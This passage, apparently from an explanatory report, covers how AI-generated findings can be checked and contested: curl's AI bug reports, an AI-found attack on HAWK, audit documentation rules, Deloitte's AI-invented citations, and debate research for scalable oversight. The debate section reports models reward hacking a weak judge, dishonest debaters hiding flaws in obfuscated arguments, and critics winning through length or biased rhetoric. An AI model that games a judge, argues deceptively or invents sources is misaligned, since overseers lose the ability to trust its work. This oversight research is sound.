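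Ten days later, on 5 November, curl received an automated email about 45 security vulnerabilities found by OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic uses AI to scan important open-source software. The project had joined the service at the request of one of its maintainers. One vulnerability was of medium severity and 44 were of low severity. Each had its own report and a reproducer that could be run, and many had a suggested patch.

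Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. A maintainer who trusted the report and applied its patch would have made curl less secure.

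The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91 per cent), but the email called all 45 vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers agreed about only five (11 per cent). The lower figure is partly due to curl having recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43 per cent of reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80 per cent of this batch.

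A reproducer can't settle this disagreement, because it only shows that the program misbehaves under certain conditions. Severity depends on whether an attacker could create those conditions, how many people use the feature, and what the attacker would gain. Stenberg complains in particular that AI tools construct strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

### Appealing against the maintainers

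A decision that a bug is harmless is also a finding, and the person who reported the bug may want to contest it. The curl project can assign its own CVE identifiers, the numbers under which a public catalogue lists known vulnerabilities, so its maintainers decide whether a bug in their own software gets one. They have reasons to be strict, because each new identifier causes security teams around the world to schedule updates, but they also save themselves work by refusing one.

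In February 2026, a reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on disputes about CVE identifiers, after curl's maintainers refused to assign one to a bug. The bug affected how curl compared a website's name with the name on its security certificate. Both sides accepted that it existed, and the maintainers had already fixed it and added tests. They had refused a CVE because the bug could matter only under a series of very unlikely conditions. According to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before ruling in curl's favour on 24 June, more than four months after the appeal began.

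The project now has a quicker way to challenge its assessments of bugs it handles in public. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), anyone may comment while a report is being assessed, and the maintainers will reconsider a severity rating if given a convincing argument. The maintainers still judge the argument themselves, so the outside appeal remains useful.

### Who pays for checking

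The cost of finding a possible flaw has fallen much faster than the cost of checking one. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

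Half an hour is also less than curl's maintainers usually need. If they had spent an average of four hours on each of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, the batch would have taken 180 hours, or more than a month of one person's full-time work. Anthropic paid for the scan, and the curl project supplied the labour. Stenberg had to enter the reports into the issue tracker himself, using a script, and spread them over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues. When he wrote about the bugs on 18 November, eleven were still unfixed, and he was considering whether curl should leave the programme.

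A finder can do more of the checking before reporting a flaw. Anthropic has people independently review other flaws that Claude models find before it reports them, and says this review is the step that limits how many it can disclose. The review slows the finder down but leaves maintainers fewer mistakes to deal with. If the finder checks whether the flaw matters in a real application, as well as whether the reproducer works, maintainers are also spared that judgement, which took most of the effort at curl.

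An employee accused on the basis of AI findings has the same problem as curl's maintainers, with less protection. A company can have its agent produce fifty allegations overnight, and the employee then has to pay an examiner to look into each one. The employee would lose the case by not replying, whereas curl's maintainers could stop accepting security reports for a month.

### An attack on HAWK

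Cryptographers have long tested one another's designs by publishing attacks on them. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Researchers, including some from Leiden University, designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that Claude Mythos Preview developed with one of the company's researchers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model fees.

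The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic published demonstration code with its paper. An outsider can test a key-recovery attack by generating a secret key, running the code without giving it that key, and checking whether it recovers the key. One success is convincing because a lucky guess is practically impossible.

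A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). But Anthropic had given the designers the attack in June, so they had weeks to study it before the announcement.

The HAWK case was easier to settle than many of curl's because cryptographers already had an estimate of how much work an attack should take. Once they accepted that an attack requiring far less work existed, they knew how serious it was. Nobody can run the attack on HAWK's larger versions, so the demonstration did not cover them, and the claim that their keys would have to double in length rests on mathematical argument.

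A second result in the same announcement rested entirely on such argument. Mythos found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect, so nobody can test it by running it. Mythos found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The researchers were not experts in cryptography. Specialists might have been quicker, but would still have had to work through the argument.

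### Hashes of sealed reports

Finders often keep a serious flaw secret until the software's maintainers have fixed it, which makes it hard to establish later who knew what and when. A finder who reveals a report after the fix might have written it by studying the fix, and a maintainer might claim that a report contained less detail than it did.

A published hash can settle part of this. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a ledger of such hashes, which it calls commitments. The procedure has four steps:

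1. The finder writes the report and computes its hash.
2. The finder publishes the hash but keeps the report private.
3. After the fix, or when an agreed period ends, the finder publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the earlier one.

If the hashes match, the finder had that exact report when the earlier hash appeared. An independent archive should hold a copy of the ledger. Otherwise, the finder could add a hash today and give it last month's date.

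Readers should not be able to work out the report from its hash, but they can test guesses against it. If a sealed report contained only a program's name and a common type of flaw, an attacker could hash thousands of likely combinations until one matched. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the report before hashing it, then revealing the string along with the report.

A commitment does not prove that the report is correct or that the finder sent it to the maintainers. It also does not stop a finder from committing to many guesses and revealing only the correct ones, so it matters how many hashes remain sealed. The maintainers' response is better evidence that the findings are real. Anthropic reported that, to its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws it had disclosed.

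The same method would also help the accused employee. The employee's examiner could give the company a hash of the examiner's conclusions before the company discloses its agent's report, then reveal the conclusions later to show that they were not tailored to the report.

### A scan that finds nothing

However many searches find nothing, a single input can still prove that a program has a flaw. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then ran its own system and filed 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Aisle sells this service and had reason to publicise the comparison, but the vulnerabilities are public. On 14 October, curl released fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, including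 one serious enough for the maintainers to bring the release forward (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

A company that answers a challenge with a clean scan of its own software offers weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the company also reports how many planted flaws the same tool found in comparable code. Even in the AI Cyber Challenge final, the systems together missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws.

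A reproducer also can't show whether anyone has ever used a flaw. Users haven't reported running into most of the problems that AI tools find in curl. Suppose the employee's examiner in the 02:14 case finds a flaw in the file server that lets an outsider act under any employee's name, and demonstrates it on a test machine. The company could no longer argue that only someone with the employee's password could have copied the file. But the examiner would still have to check the logs to find out whether an outsider copied it that night.

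## Auditing with AI: could another auditor follow the work?

Financial auditors rarely have anything like a reproducer to run. They form an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts. Those people see a short report, while the evidence stays in a file at the audit firm. Audit standards have long required that file to be clear enough for someone else to follow.

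### The experienced-auditor test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires audit records to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the procedures, their results, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

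The international standard, ISA 230, sets much the same test. The Irish regulator's text, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), allows the experienced auditor to come from inside or outside the firm. Hong Kong's version, HKICPA's *HKSA 230*, also requires auditors to explain in the file the significant professional judgements behind their conclusions.

Some of the rules in AS 1215 would help someone contest an AI finding. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, and must record disagreements within the team. They must also identify the items they inspected well enough for someone else to find them. If they sampled every 40th sales invoice starting at number 452, recording that is enough.

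The auditors have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the final file, which they must keep for seven years. They may add to it later if they record who made the addition, when and why, but they may not delete anything. If the file does not show that somebody did the work, an auditor's spoken assurance is not enough to prove it. Charles Ranson, the expert in *Weber*, could not recall what he had asked Copilot, so he would not have met this standard.

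AS 1215 governs what goes into the audit file and gives outsiders no right to read it. Its examples of likely readers include inspectors, a successor auditor and advisers to the company's audit committee, but not an employee whom the audit implicates. Clear documentation also doesn't guarantee that the procedure it describes was sound.

### What regulators have added

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) concern software that analyses a company's electronic records. They do not address AI specifically, but an AI tool that screens transactions does this kind of analysis. When auditors identify items for investigation during detailed testing, they must determine whether those items show a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. If they chose specific items to test, they must also consider whether the remaining items could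 contain a material misstatement, and do more work if that is reasonably possible. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first calendar year they cover.

Some commenters on the draft asked whether a clean result for every transaction would be sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer, but offered the example of a program that compares the quantity on every invoice with the quantity shipped. If both records come from the company, a manager who invented a sale could have invented the shipment too. Auditors may therefore need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments as well. If the company supplies those outside records electronically, auditors must either check whether it has altered them or test its controls over them.

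*AI in audit* (2025), guidance from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), suggests recording the tool's version, settings and inputs on the audit file, along with how the team checked that the data were complete and how it used the results. The firm can keep information about the tool's design and testing centrally, which saves repeating the same description in hundreds of files. A reviewer needs both sets of records, because the audit file alone might show why the tool flagged an entry but not how often it misses entries it should flag.

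A firm that buys a tool may be unable to get the tool's full development history, and the FRC accepts that the firm may have to rely on independent assurance instead. The FRC also leaves auditors to judge whether to document every run of a tool or only the last. That seems too lenient, because a team could change the settings until an awkward entry dropped off the tool's list, and a file that covered only the final run would not show that this had happened. If the entry was significant, the PCAOB's rule on contradictory information might require American auditors to keep the earlier result.

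The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) extends this advice to language models and agents. In one example, a tool that summarises board minutes first divides them into numbered sections, and the model must cite a section for everything it puts in the summary. These fixed numbers are a form of evidence binding, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The guidance also suggests that a tool could output its chain of thought to help auditors interpret a result, though the section references give a second party firmer evidence.

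### Testing 412 flagged entries

Suppose a retailer's ledger contains two million journal entries for the year. Each entry records an amount moving between accounts, such as from cash to rent. The auditors run a model that scores every entry from 0 to 100 for how unusual it looks, and it flags the 412 entries that score 80 or more.

One entry moved £48,000 from "repairs" to "equipment" at 23:40 on the last day of the year. A company usually deducts the cost of repairs from that year's profit but spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so the entry increased the year's profit. The model gave it a high score because of the late hour and because the manager who posted it rarely makes entries. Neither fact shows that the entry is wrong. That depends on whether the money bought a new lift, which counts as equipment, or paid to mend the old one, which is a repair.

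For a reviewer to test this flag and the other 411, the file would need to contain:

- the ledger data exactly as the model read them, with a hash and a check that the totals agree with the accounts
- the version of the tool, its settings and the reason for choosing 80 as the threshold
- the number and score of each flagged entry, and the features that raised the score
- the invoices, approvals and other evidence that the auditors examined, and what they concluded about each entry
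- the names of the people who did and reviewed that work, with dates
- the results of every earlier run

The invoice matters most to the manager who posted the £48,000 entry, because anyone who disputes the auditors' conclusion can read what the builders charged for without knowing anything about the model. The auditors looked at the entry because of its score, but the score should not affect their conclusion once they have the invoice. A hash-chained log of the model's run would help to show that nobody had changed the score, but that matters much less than the invoice.

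### Testing the entries that the model passed over

An investor or regulator is more likely to worry about the 1,999,588 entries that the model did not flag. To test those, a reviewer needs the score of every entry. If another 3,000 entries scored 78 or 79, a slightly lower threshold would have produced a much longer list. The FRC's 2026 guidance includes an example of a tool that scores sales contracts in a similar way. In that example, the audit file records which contracts the tool selected and why, but the FRC does not mention including the scores of the others.

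The follow-up work can also show that a model flagged correct entries and missed the mislabelled ones. In an example from the FRC's 2025 guidance, a model flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct. They realise that the unflagged journals with the same description might be the unusual ones, and discover that somebody had given them the wrong description. The transactions turn out to be genuine.

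Auditors can check a random sample of the unflagged entries, but this can't rule out rare errors. Suppose they compare 300 entries with the original invoices and find nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the unflagged entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The auditors can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of two million is 20,000 entries, which at an average of £500 each would total £10 million. To be equally confident that no more than 200 entries are wrong, the auditors would need to check about 30,000 and find no errors.

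Planting errors gives a more direct measure of what the model misses. The auditors could add 100 false entries to a copy of the ledger and run the model on it with the same settings. Suppose the model flags 90 of them, and 36 of its original 412 flags were real errors. If it catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the ledger contains about 40 real errors (36 / 0.9), so the model missed about four. With only 100 planted entries, the catch rate is uncertain, and the number missed could reasonably be from two to eight.

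This estimate depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. A model that looks for unusual entries may miss a fraud repeated every month, because the repetition makes it look normal. The FRC's example firm therefore also runs fixed rules that flag suspicious combinations of accounts however often they occur. A reviewer should ask which types of fraud the auditors planted, and could add any they left out.

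### The case for screening every entry

The same numbers also show why auditors want these tools. If 40 of the two million entries are wrong, a random sample of 412 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including even one of them. The model found 36 of the 40, and the auditors still had only 412 entries to follow up. Auditors already use simple filters, such as searching for entries posted at odd hours, so the improvement over current practice would be smaller. To measure it, a firm could run its old filters on the same planted errors.

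A screening model also examines each entry less thoroughly than a person with the invoice would. The FRC acknowledges that AI procedures may cover a whole population while giving less conclusive evidence about each item. The regulator allows firms to accept a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch material errors. That is reasonable for a tool used to decide where auditors should look. But a company that says AI has "checked" all two million entries is claiming more than the procedure supports, because nobody has compared most of them with anything outside the ledger.

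### Deloitte's invented references

Outsiders rarely see an audit file, but they can check the footnotes of a published report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Government agencies had used automated processes to cancel people's payments under the framework, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether they had acted lawfully. Deloitte charged about A$440,000 for its report, which was an assurance review of the system, not a financial audit. The department published it in July 2025.

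Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in Deloitte's report, according to Newsday (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte had cited one book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on five pages and another on a sixth. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, although she had published a different book and some blog posts with similar titles.

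The list also included a real article by Terry Carney, whose title Deloitte got wrong. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation about software design, but the journalist described it as an argument against placing excessive conditions on benefits. Someone would have to read the article to raise that objection.

The report's use of a court case called Amato had similar problems. According to emails from the department, a citation led to an unrelated migration case, and Deloitte had attributed a quotation from paragraph 9 to paragraph 30. The report also contained a quotation that does not appear in the judgment.

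Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte's apology to it had not mentioned AI as the cause. At the department's request, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, which was about 22 per cent of the total. In a letter of apology, Deloitte accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

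The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, this version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

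Deloitte maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* concluded instead that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. Both could be partly right. Some findings came from examining the system's code and business rules, so a false footnote elsewhere would not make them wrong. But if a claim stays the same when its only source turns out not to exist, readers have reason to ask what it was based on.

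Rudge and the journalist succeeded because they could look up the footnotes without Deloitte's permission. They could not check the code analysis in the same way. Deloitte had used a language model for that work too, with the department's agreement and in a computing environment the department controlled. The corrected report discloses this, but an outsider would need the code, the prompts and the model's output to test the results. The public challenge therefore covered the legal references and left the technical findings about whether the system worked as intended largely untested.

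A similar dispute began in Western Australia a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the state wants its money back for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums. Anyone with the figures can redo a sum, so outsiders can also challenge that kind of error.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Benefit claimants in the US state of Michigan had much less to check when software accused them of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was rule-based and did not use machine learning. Between 2013 and 2015, it compared unemployment claims with other records and in many cases issued fraud findings and penalties without any human decision.

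One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reported paying her $6,500 that quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, this comes to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed benefits. Robodebt, the Australian scheme at issue in the Amato case, averaged people's incomes in much the same way.

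An auditor with the claimant's weekly pay records would notice the mistake almost immediately. But the notices from Michigan's unemployment agency did not explain why it was accusing people. The agency sent many questions to online accounts that people had stopped using, and the deadlines for replying and appealing were short. It could find people guilty of fraud by default if they did not reply in time. When the state later reviewed the fully automated findings, it reversed most of them.

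MiDAS also left out the work that auditors do before a flag becomes a finding. The model flagged 412 entries in the retailer's ledger, and 376 of those entries were correct. It was still useful, because the auditors looked at the invoices before drawing any conclusion. If the company had instead accused whoever posted each flagged entry, 91 per cent of the accusations would have been false.

The claimants had a right to appeal, but the woman in the example would first have had to guess that the software had averaged her pay, much as the sub-postmasters had to account for shortfalls without seeing Horizon's error logs. If she guessed wrong, she might spend the appeal proving that she had reported her wages honestly, without mentioning the date she lost her job. A notice that listed the $500 a week would have shown her what to dispute, and she could have answered it with five payslips and a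 letter from her employer confirming her last day.

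## Two AIs argue before a judge: the debate experiments

Michigan's benefit claimants had to guess where the software had gone wrong. In principle, a second AI could look for such mistakes and explain them to whoever decides the case. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Later experiments have used stories, puzzles, mathematics and computer code, but their judges are in much the same position as a disciplinary panel that cannot read a server log.

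### From an accusation to one log line

The two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should produce truthful systems.

Suppose two systems called Alice and Bob debate whether the employee copied the customer file at 02:14, and both can search the company's logs:

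1. Alice claims that the employee did it, because the log entry names the employee's account.
2. Bob answers that the nightly backup program runs under the same account and made the copy.
3. Alice replies that the backup had finished by 02:00.
4. Bob points out that the entry attributes the copy to process 4471, and that line 18,206 of the log identifies process 4471 as the backup program.

The judge needs to read only line 18,206 of the log. Bob wins if that line names the backup program, and Alice wins if it names something else.

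A single line of argument can settle a debate only if both debaters chose their best arguments. If Alice had known of a better reply to Bob's second statement, she would have used it, so the line the judge sees is evidence about all the others. To keep debates this short, Irving and colleagues want a debater who switches to a new argument halfway through to lose. This rule makes sense for training but would be bad for an investigation, where the new argument might be true.

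### What the theory promises

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For a question *q* and statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, Alice can win if:

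∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides in her favour. If Alice makes one statement and nobody replies, H can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

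Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob knows the upper half has only 10, so he picks that half, and Alice must divide her claim again. After at most seven halvings, she is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a trillion numbers would take only 40 halvings.

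According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can decide a debate without reading the whole transcript, and the number of places the judge must check can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

These results assume that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Irving and colleagues therefore call them "analogies only". They also point out that debate fails if nobody reveals the evidence. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

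"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by each revealing three pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates when its opponent had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it did not. A company should likewise have to commit to a precise accusation before it hears the defence.

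### Judges who could not read the story

Debate between language models had its first clear success in 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports an experiment using questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. Each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

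| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several possible arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, where no one challenged a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. A panel that hears only from the company's agent is in the same position as the judges with a single adviser.

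The debaters could also quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without quotations, AI judges did worse, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They did best when they saw only quotations and no arguments. Even with the markings, they sometimes believed unverified quotations.

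Exact matching works as well for logs as for stories, and would have caught the invented quotation in Deloitte's report. But it can't detect a misleading selection. Alice could quote the part of the 02:14 entry that names the employee's account and leave out the process number that follows. The quotation would still match, and only an opponent who knew the log would point out the omission. That opponent also has to argue well, since the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

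### When the judge has the evidence too

Much of the benefit in that experiment came from giving judges information they lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. AI judges did better on all nine with a debate than with a single adviser. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate also beat answering alone, except for the weakest judge, but judges who read the text themselves did best. Without a hidden text, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

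A panel that can read the relevant part of a log should therefore read it rather than rely on two AIs to describe it. Debate is more useful when the log is too long to read, or when the panel does not know what to look for.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use AI. The judge was about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. That trade-off would suit a falsely accused employee better than a company trying to stop a thief.

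*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a simpler arrangement. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic assessed the solution and was free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

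The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, the judges treated its opinion as testimony and checked less once it had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge needs a certain level of ability. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the warning against treating an opinion as testimony applies to people as well. For example, a panel that reads "line 18,206 names the backup program" should open that line to check.

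Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these tests. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, which helps parties with little money or time. The employee's side could give the company's report and logs to one capable model, ask it for objections that cite line numbers, and pass the sound ones to the panel. Some Find Evil agents have built-in critics that also look for objections, but the proponent runs them.

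### People who already have an opinion

Disciplinary panels and juries often suspect somebody before they hear the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, involving 507 people, on judges with existing beliefs. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the one they judged. Judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards, but a single adviser produced no improvement.

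That is a substantial gain, but tossing a coin would give 50 per cent, and an employee could not reasonably accept a panel that was right 58 times in 100. A weighted vote of several people's judgments worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not help significantly. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

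An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a more consistent benefit. Debate beat a single adviser for all five types of judge tested, and the best AI judges, instructed to imitate particular kinds of people, reached 78.5 per cent accuracy. The effect of debate on AI judges evidently depends heavily on the model, the questions and the instructions, so a company that uses an AI judge should have to show how well that judge performs on similar disputes.

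### Winning by style

Style can also influence a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts and could not invent any. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a bias by making them longer, adding professional jargon, using faulty logic or moving information so that it would dominate later judgments.

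Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It worked whether the target was guilty or innocent. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The study was also too small to show which of the four techniques worked.

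The judges had not read the stories and could not look anything up in them. A panel that can open the log depends less on style, at least when the dispute is about what one line contains. If the debaters agree on what every line contains but disagree about what to infer from them, the panel is in much the same position as Liu's judges.

Length alone can sway AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic rewarded for defeating each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent.

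In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, even though many of the solutions must have been correct. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but they acknowledge that such limits can also prevent a critic from explaining a sound objection. Curl's maintainers found some AI-written bug reports accurate but far too long, which suggests that human judges would also welcome a limit. A workable rule might limit the length of the argument but allow any number of references to the log.

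*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative alternative, in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With one pair of advisers, this helped the weakest judge more than debate did, by 6.3 per cent on average, but the two stronger judges did slightly better with debate. An accused person has reason to be cautious about consensus, because if the adviser on their side gives way too easily, a disputed point becomes an agreed one and the judge may never look at it.

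### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious theoretical objection came from experiments with human debaters in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution at the time.

A mathematical example shows why the honest side can lose even when it knows the answer. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Because 8,051 is small, he can also find the factors, 83 and 97, and point to the range where Alice is wrong. But if the number is a 600-digit product of two large primes, the quick test still works, while nobody has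 published a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Bob and Alice both know that one of her claims is false, but neither knows which. If the rules require Bob to pick a false claim, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

Something similar could happen in an investigation. Suppose the company's agent argues that a person rather than a program copied the file, based on 400 small inferences about the timing of network traffic. The employee's side has a door record showing the employee was elsewhere, so it has good reason to think at least one inference is wrong. If exactly one is wrong and nobody can tell which, a guess has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. A fair procedure should therefore let the employee challenge the conclusion with the door record, without first having to find the faulty inference.

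### Writing out every step

One reply is to ban arguments that skip over details. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial such as 50² is 2,500, whereas 2^50 is about a million billion. The method also covers AI systems that behave randomly, which the original proposal did not.

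The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. A liar can no longer claim that a range contains no factor and leave the other side to find one. If every step is small enough to check, the honest side can find a false one and show it to the judge, who needs to check only that step. Alice could not make her argument about the 600-digit number, because the list of possible factors would be too long to write.

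This approach works only if the complete argument has a manageable length and people can judge every step. It suits a finding such as "line 18,206 names the backup program" much better than one that depends on thousands of weak clues, because the company would have to explain in advance how it interpreted each clue and why. An audit file comes closer to meeting these conditions than most AI reports do.

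### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter arguments but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, whereas before he had to find the false one. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his figure is too high or too low, and she gains if she is right. She divides that claim in turn and the debate continues, until human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in the last round.

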